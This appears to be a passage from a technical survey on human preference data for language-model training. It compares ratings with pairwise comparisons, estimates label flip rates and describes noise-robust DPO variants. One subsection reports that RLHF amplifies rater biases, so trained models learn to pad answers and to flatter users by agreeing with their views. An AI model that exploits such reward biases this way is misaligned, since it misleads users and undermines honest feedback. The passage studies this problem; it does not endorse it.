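Giving raters something to compare against can also change reliability. In *MUSHRA-1S* (2025), people rated the sound quality of compressed speech. A five-point test was perhaps slightly less sensitive to differences between systems than tests with longer scales, but it also lacked the reference recordings that listeners heard in the other tests. The researchers considered the effect small and suggested that examples the raters had heard beforehand helped them use the five points consistently.

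*Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output* (Santhanam and Shaikh, 2019) shows that giving raters a reference can make their ratings more consistent. Groups of 40 crowd workers rated chatbot replies to 50 conversations. One group used a six-point scale. Another saw a human reply with a fixed score of 100 and scored each chatbot reply relative to it, from 0 to 999. For readability, the intraclass correlation for consistency was 0.75 on the six-point scale and 0.95 on the scale with the reference. For coherence, it was 0.83 and 0.92. These figures probably describe the reliability of the average rating from all 40 workers, because they are mostly much lower for smaller groups.

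Santhanam and Shaikh conclude that continuous scales give more consistent ratings, but much of the advantage seems to have come from fixing the human reply's score at 100 as a reference. A third group used the same open-ended numbers, but a formula set the human reply's score separately for each conversation. Consistency was lower in this group, at 0.83 for readability and 0.81 for coherence, and the coherence figure was slightly below that of the six-point scale.

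The reference may have made the ratings less valid, too. Readability and coherence ratings correlated at only 0.10 on the six-point scale, so workers were treating them as separate qualities. The correlation was 0.79 when the human reply was fixed at 100. Santhanam and Shaikh suspect that workers were anchoring on the number they were given, which would make their scores more alike without making them better judgements.

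## Are comparisons more reliable than ratings?

Comparisons give raters a reference point. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) repeats the usual view that comparing outputs is simpler than rating them and often produces higher agreement. Studies that collected both comparisons and ratings of the same outputs generally find a smaller advantage than this view suggests, and some find almost none.

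### What a comparison removes and what it loses

Comparisons remove differences in severity between raters. Ana and Ben both prefer answer Z to answer W, and we can see that they agree without knowing how severe either of them is. Ratings don't remove these differences when two reviewers each score a different paper, as in the opening example of *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (2018).

This advantage disappears if one person rates both answers. Suppose two answers differ by 15 points in quality and a rater's error on each has a standard deviation of 15. If she rates them separately on a slider, the better answer gets the higher score 76% of the time. That falls to 69% if different people rate the two answers and their severity also has a standard deviation of 15. If one person compares the answers by making the same two ratings in her head and subtracting, she is again right 76% of the time.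 She does better than that only if seeing both answers makes her judgement more precise. For example, halving the error in the difference would raise the figure to 92%.

A comparison records less information than a rating. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) counts it as a single bit, the answer to one yes/no question. But in the experiments in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), people made different kinds of errors when comparing than when rating, so sorting ratings to produce comparisons may not give the same information as asking for comparisons directly. In the 2014 paper's experiments, ratings often had significantly more error per judgement, but comparisons gave better estimates only when their own error was low enough.

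Comparisons are hard to make when two outputs are nearly equal, and they don't show when both are bad. If two answers each recommend a fatal dose, one is still chosen as the better answer. There are also many more pairs to compare than outputs to rate, with 1,225 pairs in a set of only 50 outputs.

### Translations on five points and in pairs

Kreutzer and colleagues tested both ratings and comparisons, then trained translation systems on the results. They had two systems translate TED talks from German into English, and kept 400 pairs of translations that were similar in length but differed most in quality according to an automatic measure. Sixteen students rated the 800 translations one at a time on a five-point scale. Fourteen chose between the two translations in each pair, or marked no preference. A quarter of the items appeared twice.

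| Krippendorff's alpha | Five-point ratings | Choices between two |
|---|---|---|
| Different raters | 0.231 | 0.239 |
| Different raters, standardised | 0.282 | Not applicable |
| Same rater, average | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Different raters, only the most self-consistent people | 0.51 (8 of 16 left) | 0.39 (5 of 14 left) |
| Different raters, without the most disputed items | 0.32 | 0.35 |

Agreement between raters was practically the same in both formats, even though choosing pairs with large quality gaps should have made the comparisons easier. However, the two alphas don't measure quite the same thing. When raters agree that both translations of a difficult sentence are poor, this raises the alpha for ratings but not the alpha for comparisons, because in a comparison raters only say which translation is better.

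People agreed with themselves more when comparing than when rating, but with so few raters the difference of 0.11 has a margin of error of about 0.15. The true difference could be slightly negative or as large as 0.26. For agreement between raters, a significance test showed that standardising improved the ratings significantly, and that the ratings did not differ significantly from the comparisons before or after standardising. A weakness of this test is that it treated 331 pairs of raters as separate observations, although they came from only 30 people.

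The filtered results are even less certain. Kreutzer and colleagues dropped raters whose self-consistency fell below a threshold, which they set at 0.49 for ratings and 0.66 for comparisons after seeing how agreement changed. Ratings were more reliable with this filter, but comparisons were more reliable when they dropped disputed items instead. A small study can show that neither format was dramatically better for these students, but we can't conclude much about people in general from a ranking that depends on the researchers' choice of filter.

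The reward models predicted translation quality better when trained on ratings than on comparisons. Their predictions had a rank correlation with an automatic quality measure of 0.22 for ratings and 0.13 for comparisons (ignoring the sign, which is negative because the measure counts errors). Training a translation system on these predictions raised its BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100, from 27.0 to 28.1 with ratings and to 27.8 with comparisons.

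Kreutzer and colleagues attribute this to the standardised ratings being more reliable, but their own control experiment suggests otherwise. They repeated the training with artificial feedback that contained no human error. The correlations were 0.26 for ratings and 0.13 for comparisons, and the BLEU scores were 28.2 and 27.8. Ratings kept about the same advantage without human inconsistency, so the advantage probably came from ratings carrying more information, or from the way the models learned from them.

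### The same outputs in both formats

Differences between groups of raters matter less when the same people use both formats. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 graduate students judge 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Each student rated 80 answers one at a time from 1 to 5. At another time, they compared the same answers in pairs and marked how much better the winner was. Two students judged each pair, and their agreement, measured by quadratic kappa, was 0.48 for the ratings and 0.43 for the graded comparisons.

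Those two figures concern different questions, so Dsouza and Kovatchev also used each student's ratings to work out which answer that student preferred. Students agreed on the winner, or on a tie, for 54% of pairs when the result was derived from ratings and 59% when they chose directly. Weighted kappa was 0.38 for ratings and 0.40 for direct choices. They conclude that there is no evidence that comparisons give better data.

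Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with professional translators in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*. The same three translators judged each text in three ways: marking errors in one translation at a time, marking errors in two translations side by side, and choosing the better of the two. When they marked errors, the translation with fewer or milder errors counted as the winner.

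Choosing the better of two translations barely improved agreement over marking errors in one translation at a time. Marking errors in both side by side helped more, raising alpha from 0.218 to 0.251 for Chinese to English and from 0.235 to 0.359 for English to German. When both translations contained the same error, translators who saw them separately marked it consistently 27% of the time for Chinese to English and 45% for English to German. Seeing them together raised this to 68% and 79%. So showing both translations together helped more than replacing detailed judgements with a choice, although choosing cost about a third less.

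Comparisons were more reliable than ratings when experts on Chinese art judged paintings. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 15 experts judged 150 paintings, none of them AI outputs, on five qualities such as composition. Five experts rated each painting from 1 to 5 and, after a two-day break, compared it with others of the same type. Although they could consult reference paintings for each score while rating, the experts' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. One expert gave a 1 or 5 in 10% of ratings, and another in 81%.

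When Zhao, Lin and colleagues turned each expert's judgements into a ranking of the paintings, the experts' rankings agreed more when they were based on comparisons (Kendall's W of 0.795) than on ratings (0.697). But each painting's place in an expert's ranking came from about 24 comparisons in the first case and a single rating in the second. Agreement on individual pairs is a fairer test, and by that measure Fleiss' kappa was 0.373 for comparisons and 0.306 for ratings. Practice may explain part of this gap, because every expert did the comparisons second and already knew the paintings.

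The comparisons took 108 hours of expert time and the ratings took 7. A single expert's comparisons, which would take about 22 hours for the whole collection, gave a ranking that correlated at 0.860 with the ranking from all five experts' comparisons. Three experts' ratings, which would take about 4 hours in total for the whole collection, correlated at 0.910 with the full panel's ratings. A developer who pays by the hour should probably buy ratings from several experts rather than comparisons from one.

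HelpSteer2, one of the chatbot datasets from the earlier section on agreement, also contains both ratings and comparisons. Its annotators saw two answers, rated each on five-point scales, then chose the one they preferred. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports a quadratic kappa of 0.465 for the original helpfulness ratings, and *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports 0.489 for the original preferences. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found 0.389 for the difference between two ratings, which is closer to what a comparison measures.

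| Agreement on which output is better | Coefficient | Worked out from single judgements | Chosen directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dsouza and Kovatchev | Weighted kappa | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Song and colleagues, Chinese to English | Alpha | 0.218 | 0.238 |
| Song and colleagues, English to German | Alpha | 0.235 | 0.240 |
| Zhao, Lin and colleagues | Fleiss' kappa | 0.306 | 0.373 |
| HelpSteer2 | Quadratic kappa | 0.389 | 0.489 |

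Direct comparison does better in every row, by 0.005 to 0.10. The largest gap is hard to interpret, because HelpSteer2's ratings could tie while its comparisons had to produce a winner. In *Comparing Rating Scales and Preference Judgements in Language Evaluation*, Belz and Kow ran three pairs of experiments on computer-generated text. People who marked which text was better, and by how much, agreed more with themselves and with each other than people who used rating scales.

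Both papers also report much higher figures for HelpSteer2, but these describe filtered data. After the project removed unreliable annotators and kept the three most similar ratings for each answer, kappa for helpfulness rose to 0.706. For the preferences, Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar judgements of each pair and dropped the pair if these were still more than two points apart on a scale from −3 to 3. Kappa rose to 0.843, and to 0.878 when they also dropped pairs with an average near zero.

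A filter like this would make almost any data look reliable. If three people chose answers at random on the same scale, and a researcher kept only the pairs on which their answers fell within two points of each other, quadratic kappa would be about 0.83. The two-point rule would remove 72% of the pairs in that case, but it removed only 10% of Wang and colleagues' pairs, which is better evidence than kappa that their annotators agreed.

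### Do both formats pick the same winner?

People could be equally reliable in both formats and still favour different answers. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, report that they do so more often than not. They collected ratings from 1 to 7 and direct comparisons for 500 pairs of answers from a small language model, and found that the two formats disagreed for 58% of pairs. Each cell below shows a share of all 500 pairs, after combining three people's judgements in each format:

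| | Comparison: tie | Comparison: A wins | Comparison: B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Ratings favour A | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Ratings favour B | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

Ratings and comparisons agree in 40.6% of cases and disagree in 59.4%. In their text, Bansal and colleagues report 58% disagreement for people and 59.4% for an AI judge, but their tables reverse these figures.

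How ties are counted matters far more than this slip. In 45.0% of cases, one format gave a tie and the other a winner, while the two formats gave opposite winners in only 14.2%. Two answers that both deserve a 5 out of 7 can easily differ enough for someone to prefer one, so many of the "contradictions" with a tie in one format are expected with a seven-point scale. Reversals are still fairly common. About a third of the pairs with a winner in both formats had different winners.

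Different people also worked on the two formats, 13 on each, so the mismatches don't show individuals contradicting themselves. If a tie in only one format counts as half a match, agreement between the formats rises to 63.1%. By the same rule, one annotator's comparisons matched the majority of three others 62.7% of the time. Changing the format seems to have added little to the ordinary disagreement between people, although labels that combine three judgements should match each other somewhat better than one person matches a majority.

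Bansal and colleagues attribute the conflicts partly to the answers being close, since those in conflicting pairs had more similar ratings. They also think people pay attention to different qualities in each format. They write in their summary that annotators rated denser answers higher but preferred accuracy when comparing. The opposite happened in the example they discuss. People who compared two answers chose the dense one because the other was dull, while people who rated them marked the dense one down.

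In another test, people saw both answers together and rated each from 1 to 7. These ratings disagreed with the separate ratings about which answer was better for 58% of pairs, as often as the direct comparisons had. Either seeing both answers together changes what people value, or most of the disagreement is noise that would appear in any second round of rating. Repeating the separate ratings would have shown which explanation is right, but Bansal and colleagues don't report doing this.

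Dsouza and Kovatchev come closer to an answer because their students used both formats. A student's ratings and comparisons gave the same result for 60% of pairs and opposite winners for 12%. Agreement was higher between one student's two formats (weighted kappa 0.50) than between two students who both made comparisons (0.40), so changing the person altered the outcome more than changing the format.

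They also found that the two formats mostly produced strong disagreement on different pairs (the correlation was 0.2), and concluded that difficulty depends more on the task than on the answers. But with only two students per pair, a single slip can make an easy pair look disputed, so the correlation would be low even if the same pairs were difficult in both formats.

The two formats matched much better in HelpSteer2, where the combined preferences correlated at 0.90 with the difference between the combined helpfulness ratings. Those annotators chose a winner right after rating both answers and probably tried to be consistent.

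Seeing two answers side by side may also draw raters' attention to irrelevant differences. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, added distracting features to answers and found that AI judges reversed their preference in about 35% of comparisons, while absolute scores flipped in only 9% of cases. The test used no human raters, so it only suggests that people might have the same problem.

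The format can affect which trained model seems better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on an AI judge's ratings and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people compared the picked answers with a reference model's, those picked by the ratings-trained reward model won 39.2% of the time, and those picked by the comparison-trained one won 45.1%. When people rated the answers instead, the ratings-trained reward model led by 0.7 percentage points. The 5.9-point gap in the comparisons has a margin of error of about 6 points, so a larger test is needed to confirm the reversal.

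### Graded comparisons and best-worst choices

Graded comparisons keep some of the information that is lost when annotators only pick the better answer. Wang and colleagues' annotators chose among six options, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", with no tie allowed. A seventh option let them mark pairs in which neither answer was valid, which ordinary comparisons don't record. Among pairs whose answers had the same helpfulness rating, 45.5% still had an overall preference, so the comparison separated some answers that the five-point scale did not.

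Asking raters how much better one answer is than another brings back part of the private scale. Ben's level still cancels out, but his small spread still affects his judgments. He may call an answer "slightly better" where Ana, who sees the same gap in quality, calls it "much better".

The strengths were useful in training all the same. Wang and colleagues multiplied the training penalty for each pair by its strength $m$, which was 1, 2 or 3:

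$$\text{penalty} = -m \log P(\text{chosen answer preferred})$$

A wrong prediction about a "much better" pair then counts three times as much as one about a "slightly better" pair. They tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs in which one answer is known to be better. Accuracy was 91.5% without the preference strengths and 92.7% with them. A model trained on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0%, and one trained first on ratings and then on graded comparisons scored 93.7%. The 0.3-point difference between ratings alone and graded comparisons alone could be chance on a test of this size, so the two formats were about equally useful for training.

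Best-worst scaling shows a rater several items, usually four, and asks for the best and the worst. If the rater picks A as best and D as worst, this implies that A beats B, C and D, and that B and C both beat D. The two answers settle five of the six possible comparisons, all except B against C. An item's score is the percentage of times people chose it as best minus the percentage of times they chose it as worst.

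*Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017) compared ratings with best-worst choices on 3,207 English words and short phrases. Crowd workers judged how positive each one was, making about 64,000 judgements on a nine-point scale and about 64,000 through best-worst choices. When the researchers split each set of judgements in half and correlated the rankings from the two halves, the correlation was 0.95 for ratings and 0.98 for best-worst choices. The gap was much larger for positive phrases containing a negation, such as "nothing wrong", where the correlation was 0.17 for ratings and 0.79 for best-worst choices.

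The comparison treats a best-worst task as equal to one rating, although it involves reading four items and making two decisions. Each term appeared in 80 best-worst judgements but 20 ratings. By the usual formula for how reliability grows with more data, about 2.6 times as many ratings would also have reached 0.98. The advantage would vanish if a best-worst task took about 2.6 times as long as a rating. Kiritchenko and Mohammad did not compare the effort involved, and four long chatbot answers take longer to read than four words.

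They had good reason to correlate rankings instead of calculating kappa, because disagreement can be informative, as *Word Affect Intensities* (2017), which also used best-worst choices, points out. If half the raters pick "furious" as the angriest word and half pick "enraged", the two words end up with similar scores, as they should. Ordinary comparisons work the same way, because the Bradley-Terry model turns an even split into equal rewards. So if several people judge each pair, low agreement on near ties is less of a problem than one would conclude from kappa.

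### When biased ratings lose to comparisons

In *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023) mathematically model a system that must learn the best response to each situation from a fixed set of human judgements. They assume that the rater distorts the true reward $r$, but that a better response always has a higher expected rating. In their main example, rewards run from 0 to 1 and the expected rating is $r^2$.

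This distortion makes poor responses harder to tell apart when ratings contain random error. True rewards of 0.1 and 0.2 become expected ratings of 0.01 and 0.04, so the gap shrinks from 0.1 to 0.03. The error in an average of $n$ ratings shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, but converting an average near zero back into a reward means taking its square root, which leaves an error proportional to $1/n^{1/4}$. In the worst case, halving the system's shortfall from the best possible choices therefore takes 16 times as many ratings, but only four times as many comparisons.

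That result assumes that the comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry model with the true, undistorted rewards, so only the ratings are biased. When Ji and colleagues applied the same distortion to both formats, the advantage of comparisons disappeared. In a simple case with two possible responses,

$$\frac{\text{ratings needed}}{\text{comparisons needed}} < \frac{\sigma^2}{4}$$

where $\sigma^2$ measures the random error in a rating. Ratings need fewer samples whenever $\sigma$ is 2 or less, and 2 is already twice the length of the whole reward scale.

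The second result is lopsided too. With rewards limited to the range from 0 to 1, the Bradley-Terry formula implies that people prefer the best possible response to the worst only 73% of the time. Real raters would choose an excellent answer over a useless one far more often, so the theorem's assumptions favor ratings.

Ji and colleagues infer that human comparisons probably contain less bias than ratings, because comparisons have worked so well in practice. But that success could have other causes, such as the way developers trained on comparisons, and the theorems don't test how people behave. The rating model in the paper also uses a single bias function for all raters, so it omits the problem that comparisons solve most directly, which is that scores from lenient and severe raters get mixed together.

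## What does unreliable feedback do to the trained model?

Developers can measure how often raters agree and, under simple assumptions, use that to estimate the flip rate, which is the share of recorded comparisons that favor the worse response. They can't see which comparisons those are.

### From agreement to flip rate

Suppose every pair of answers has one correct winner, and each rater independently picks the loser at a rate $e$. The earlier formula for self-agreement then also gives the agreement between two people:

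$$\text{agreement} = (1-e)^2 + e^2 = 1 - 2e(1-e)$$

OpenAI's researchers agreed with one another on 73% of summary comparisons, which implies a flip rate of about 16%. Anthropic's 63% implies about 24.5%.

Both estimates assume that the two raters are equally fallible. Anthropic's figure comes from comparing crowd workers with researchers, and if the researchers were always right, the workers' flip rate would be 37%. The same doubt applies to the widely quoted estimate that 20% to 40% of preferences in training data are wrong, which comes from *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024). The paper's figure for crowd workers, 19% to 37%, counts every disagreement with a reference judgement as the worker's error. If the reference raters erred as often as the workers, the workers' true error rate would be about 11% to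 24.5%.

The formula also assumes that raters are equally likely to err on every pair. If they instead never erred on 46% of the pairs and guessed at random on the rest, they would still agree 73% of the time, but the flip rate would be 27%. The formula gives the lowest flip rate that fits the agreement, as long as raters do at least as well as chance on every pair.

Differences in taste look just like errors. If 84% of people prefer one answer and 16% the other, two of them picked at random will agree 73% of the time even if nobody makes a mistake. For Zhao and colleagues' experts, the formula gives a flip rate of 10%, about three times the rate of mistakes implied by how often they agree with themselves.

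Shared errors, by contrast, make the formula underestimate the flip rate. If all raters pick the wrong answer for the same reason, as the Python students probably did when they ran only easy tests, they agree perfectly and the formula gives a flip rate of zero.

### Random flips shrink the reward

If a share $p$ of raters would choose answer A without errors, and labels then flip at rate $e$, the share recorded for A is

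$$(1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p)$$

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, use this formula to correct for flips. With a flip rate of 16%, a true preference of 0.90 enters the dataset as 0.77. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between the two answers' rewards shrinks from 2.2 to 1.2:

| True share preferring A | True reward gap | Gap with 16% flips | Gap with 24.5% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
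| 60% | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 1.6 | 1.1 |

A still has the higher reward in every row, as it would at any flip rate below 50%. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model only has to put answers in the right order. If a developer generates 500 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, it makes no difference whether that answer leads by 1.2 or 2.2.

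The size of the gaps between rewards matters more in reinforcement learning, which usually weighs the reward against a penalty for moving away from the original model. Halving every reward has the same effect as doubling the penalty, so the model learns less from the feedback. Weakening the penalty can't fully compensate, because large gaps shrink by a greater proportion than small ones. When 16% of labels are flipped, no gap can exceed about 1.7, so the gap between an excellent answer and a useless one is much like the gap between an excellent answer and a mediocre one.

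The order is also reliable only if there is enough data. For closely matched answers, estimating a preference as precisely as with error-free labels takes $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many comparisons, where $e$ is the flip rate. That is 2.2 times at a flip rate of 16%, 3.8 times at 24.5%, 25 times at 40% and 100 times at 45%.

Sun, Shen and Ton compared reward models in over 12,000 runs, using simulated raters who made more mistakes when two answers were close in quality. The Bradley-Terry model did best when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. Above that, a simpler method, which predicts separately for each answer whether it won its comparison, lost less performance.

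### Shared biases grow during training

More data averages out random flips in the ratings, but not a bias that raters share. Suppose raters treat 100 extra words as worth 0.2 units of reward. A larger dataset only makes the estimate of 0.2 more precise. The model can then gain one unit of reward by adding 500 words, which is easier than writing a better answer.

The bias in the data can be small. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an estimate that a preference for longer answers matches 57.1% of people's choices on Chatbot Arena and 57.7% in PRISM, compared with 50% by chance. It also cites research showing that RLHF greatly amplifies a slight preference for length.

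*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses the same process for flattery. When one answer agrees with the user and the other is true, raters may lean towards the agreeable one. If they do, training makes the model more agreeable, even with unlimited data and a reward model that fits the data perfectly. Raters do seem to lean that way. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes an analysis of existing human preference data in which raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views.

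Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), says length and formatting biases are easier to detect and reduce than flattery, which rating instructions often don't mention. But correcting one bias can strengthen another. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that when developers suppress length, training is most likely to increase flattery and expressions of confidence instead. It also reports that two methods of removing length bias more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people wanted the longer answer.

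### Experiments that add wrong labels

Researchers measure the damage by deliberately flipping labels and training on the result. Many use direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly to make chosen answers more likely relative to rejected ones.

Gao and colleagues treated a large reward model's judgments as the correct labels. A smaller language model wrote summaries and chat replies, the reward model picked the better ones, and the researchers corrupted 5% to 50% of these picks. After training, they measured how often the new model's output beat the original model's, according to the same reward model.

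Xu and colleagues repeat the best-known result, that flipping 10% more of the labels can reduce performance by 30%. Both figures are percentage points, and the result applies only when the labels are already very bad. A ten-point increase in the flip rate lowers the win rate by less than ten points when the flip rate is below 30%, and by 20 to 30 points when it is above 40%. Training still improved the model when 45% of the labels were flipped, but made it worse at 50%.

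This pattern matches the arithmetic, because labels lose their remaining information as the flip rate rises from 40% to 50%. The flip rates of 16% and 24.5% estimated above are in the range where extra flips do less damage. However, Gao and colleagues simulated the errors and used models with 770 million parameters, which are tiny by current standards.

Newer experiments disagree about how much random flips matter:

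| Source | Trained model | Added errors | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) | Reward model | 25% random labels | RewardBench accuracy | 84.3% | 80.4% |
| *Beyond Binary Preferences* | Reward model | 50% random labels | RewardBench accuracy | 84.3% | 75.7% |
| Cho and colleagues | Pythia-2.8B, DPO | 20% random flips | Accuracy on test pairs | 63.3% | 62.9% |
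| Cho and colleagues | Pythia-2.8B, DPO | 20% flips chosen by length | Accuracy on test pairs | 63.3% | 54.3% |
| Cho and colleagues | Mistral-7B, SimPO | 20% random flips | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | 32.1% | 25.1% |

A random label is right about half the time, so the first two rows correspond to flip rates of roughly 12.5% and 25%. SimPO is a variant of DPO, and AlpacaEval 2 is a benchmark in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. The win rates here and below are corrected for answer length.

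The middle rows, from *Learning Where It Matters* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026), are the clearest evidence that the kind of error matters. Flipping a fifth of the labels at random lowered accuracy by 0.4 points. Flipping the same share to favour shorter answers lowered it by 9.0 points, because the model could learn that pattern.

The last row shows that random flips can still do serious harm. Win rates depend on what the model writes, not only on whether it ranks two given answers correctly, so win rates and ranking accuracy can diverge. But the model, training method and data also differ between these rows, so the cause of the different results is unclear.

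The "before" figures for Pythia also come from training on data with errors, since that model learned from Anthropic's human comparisons. If 24.5% of those comparisons were already wrong, flipping 20% at random would raise the error rate only to about 35%, because some flips would correct wrong labels.

### Keeping only the pairs people agree on

One remedy is to discard the comparisons that raters disagree on. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues tested this in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (2024), using a simulated two-legged robot that had to learn to stand, walk and run. Fifty people judged each pair of clips, and the majority answer became the label.

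In the first round, 173 pairs had a usable label. The researchers trained on the 100 pairs with the highest agreement, the 100 with the lowest, or 100 chosen at random. The table shows how well the robot then did, where 1 is the performance of a robot trained on the task's programmed reward:

| Pairs used for training | Standing | Walking | Running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 most agreed | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
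| 100 at random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| 100 least agreed | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

Training on the pairs with the most agreement gave worse results than training on randomly selected pairs for standing and walking. It did slightly better for running, but the difference was within one standard deviation. Training on the pairs with the least agreement gave the worst results on every task, so agreement still mattered.

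One likely reason is that the majority vote had already removed most of the random error. Even if each person were wrong 40% of the time, a majority of 50 independent raters would pick the wrong clip only about 6% of the time. Raters then disagree mostly on pairs that are close in quality, and discarding those pairs removes useful information. A reward model trained only on obvious cases, such as a step compared with a fall, doesn't learn to tell a good step from a slightly better one.

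The reward model also learns from close pairs which movements are about equally good. After the first round, robots trained on human labels did better than robots trained on labels computed from the programmed reward. Metcalf and colleagues attribute this to the ties and weak preferences in the human labels, since the computed labels never included a tie.

People can also agree on something other than the programmed goal. Agreement between raters (Fleiss' kappa) rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last, yet after the last round the robots trained on human labels fell behind those trained on computed labels, averaging 0.61 against 0.96 for standing. The robot trained to walk from human feedback learned to run instead, with both feet off the ground. Its raters may have been satisfied with that, but the programmed reward was not designed to favor running.

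Filtering worked better for Gao and colleagues, who had only one label per pair and so no majority vote to remove errors. When errors fell mostly on close pairs, discarding the closer pairs improved the trained model, even though it removed over half the data. Filtering didn't help against random flips, which are just as common among clear pairs, and very strict filtering did harm because it left too little data. These results are optimistic because the researchers identified close pairs using the true rewards, which a real developer doesn't have.

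A developer can reverse suspicious labels instead of discarding them. *RLTHF* (2025) describes training a reward model on human comparisons, then flipping every label that contradicted the model's prediction. This reversed 25% of the labels in Anthropic's dataset and 20% in OpenAI's summary dataset. Models trained on the altered labels improved more than models trained on the originals. Because the reward model had learned from thousands of comparisons, this method could correct isolated mistakes, but it would also reverse labels that reflected a rater's unusual taste.

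### Training that expects errors

Other methods keep all the labels and change how strongly each one affects the model. Let $p$ now be the probability the model itself assigns to the recorded choice. DPO weights its update towards that choice by $1-p$. The labels with the lowest $p$ therefore affect the model most, although they are also the most likely to be wrong.

Xu and colleagues compare three corrections:

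- **cDPO** subtracts the flip rate $e$ from the strength. At a flip rate of 16%, the model stops becoming more confident once $p$ reaches 84%.
- **rDPO** adds $e/(1-2e)$. Correct labels then pull too hard, by just enough to cancel the pull of flipped labels on average.
- **FA-DPO**, their own method, multiplies the strength by $\frac{(1-2e)p}{(1-2e)p+e}$, which is small when the model finds the label implausible.

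The table shows the resulting strengths at a flip rate of 16%:

| Method | Label the model expects ($p$ = 0.90) | Label the model finds implausible ($p$ = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| cDPO | −0.06 | 0.79 |
| rDPO | 0.34 | 1.19 |
| FA-DPO | 0.08 | 0.17 |

cDPO and rDPO use one flip rate for all pairs, which Xu and colleagues consider unrealistic. FA-DPO estimates a rate for each pair from the answers' lengths, how predictable their wording is, and how far apart the model places them. If the estimate for a pair exceeds 50%, the method can train towards the rejected answer.

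In the extended version, *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), plain DPO and SimPO deteriorated fastest as flips increased, cDPO and rDPO held up moderately well, and FA-DPO did best. Fixed corrections such as rDPO do less well on data with no added flips. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports AlpacaEval 2 win rates of 28.1% for Mistral-7B and 37.3% for Llama-3-8B with rDPO, compared with 28.5% and 40.8% with plain DPO.

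A correction for random errors can also reduce accuracy when errors follow a pattern. Cho and colleagues tested Dr.DPO, another method designed for noisy labels, with 20% of labels flipped according to length. Its accuracy was 49.2%, about the same as guessing and below plain DPO's 54.3%.

Their own method gives less weight to pairs whose preference weakens most when they slightly change the model's parameters. When 20% of labels were flipped at random, 30.1% of the labels in the lowest-weighted fifth of pairs were flipped. That is better than the 20% expected by chance, but about 70% of the labels in that fifth were still correct. The method's win rate with Mistral-7B also fell by about eight points, from 35.7% without the flips to 27.8% with them.

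### Estimating which raters to trust

If a dataset records who gave each label, a developer can estimate how reliable each rater is. The standard method comes from a 1979 paper by Dawid and Skene, and it works even though nobody knows the correct answers:

1. Guess the correct answer for each item, for example by majority vote.
2. Count how often each rater matches these guesses.
3. Estimate the answers again, giving more weight to raters who matched more often.
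4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose a rater who is right 95% of the time chooses A, and two raters who are each right 60% of the time choose B. If A and B were equally likely beforehand, the odds in favour of A are (0.95/0.05) × (0.40/0.60)², or about 8 to 1, even though a majority vote would pick B.

This needs several raters per item, but many training datasets have only one. RE-PO gets around the problem by using the model in training as a second opinion. If a rater's estimated reliability is $\eta$, the probability that the label is correct is

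$$w = \frac{p\,\eta}{p\,\eta + (1-p)(1-\eta)}$$

When a rater with an estimated reliability of 0.80 makes a choice that the model gives a probability of 0.10, $w$ is 0.31. The model then trains with a weight of 31% on the recorded label and 69% on its opposite. The rater's estimated reliability moves towards the average $w$ of their labels. Cao and colleagues prove that these estimates converge on the true reliabilities if the model's probabilities are already correct. They acknowledge that a badly misaligned model could instead give high weight to wrong labels.

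On MultiPref, which has 227 identified raters, RE-PO raised DPO's win rate from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama-3-8B and from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral-7B. The largest gain, from 28.5% to 35.5%, came on a dataset with no rater identities, where the method treated all labels as one person's. That gain depended on a starting reliability of 0.90; with 0.55, 0.75 or 0.99, the win rate was only about 31%.

In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, Huang, Zong and colleagues stay closer to Dawid and Skene. Their method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization, estimates how often each rater chooses A, B or a tie for each possible true answer. It drops pairs whose estimated true answer is a tie and gives the rest more weight when reliable raters agree. On MultiPref, the win rate for Llama-3-8B rose from 35.6% with plain DPO to 38.3%.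 Dropping the pairs that raters had marked as least certain gave only 36.1%.

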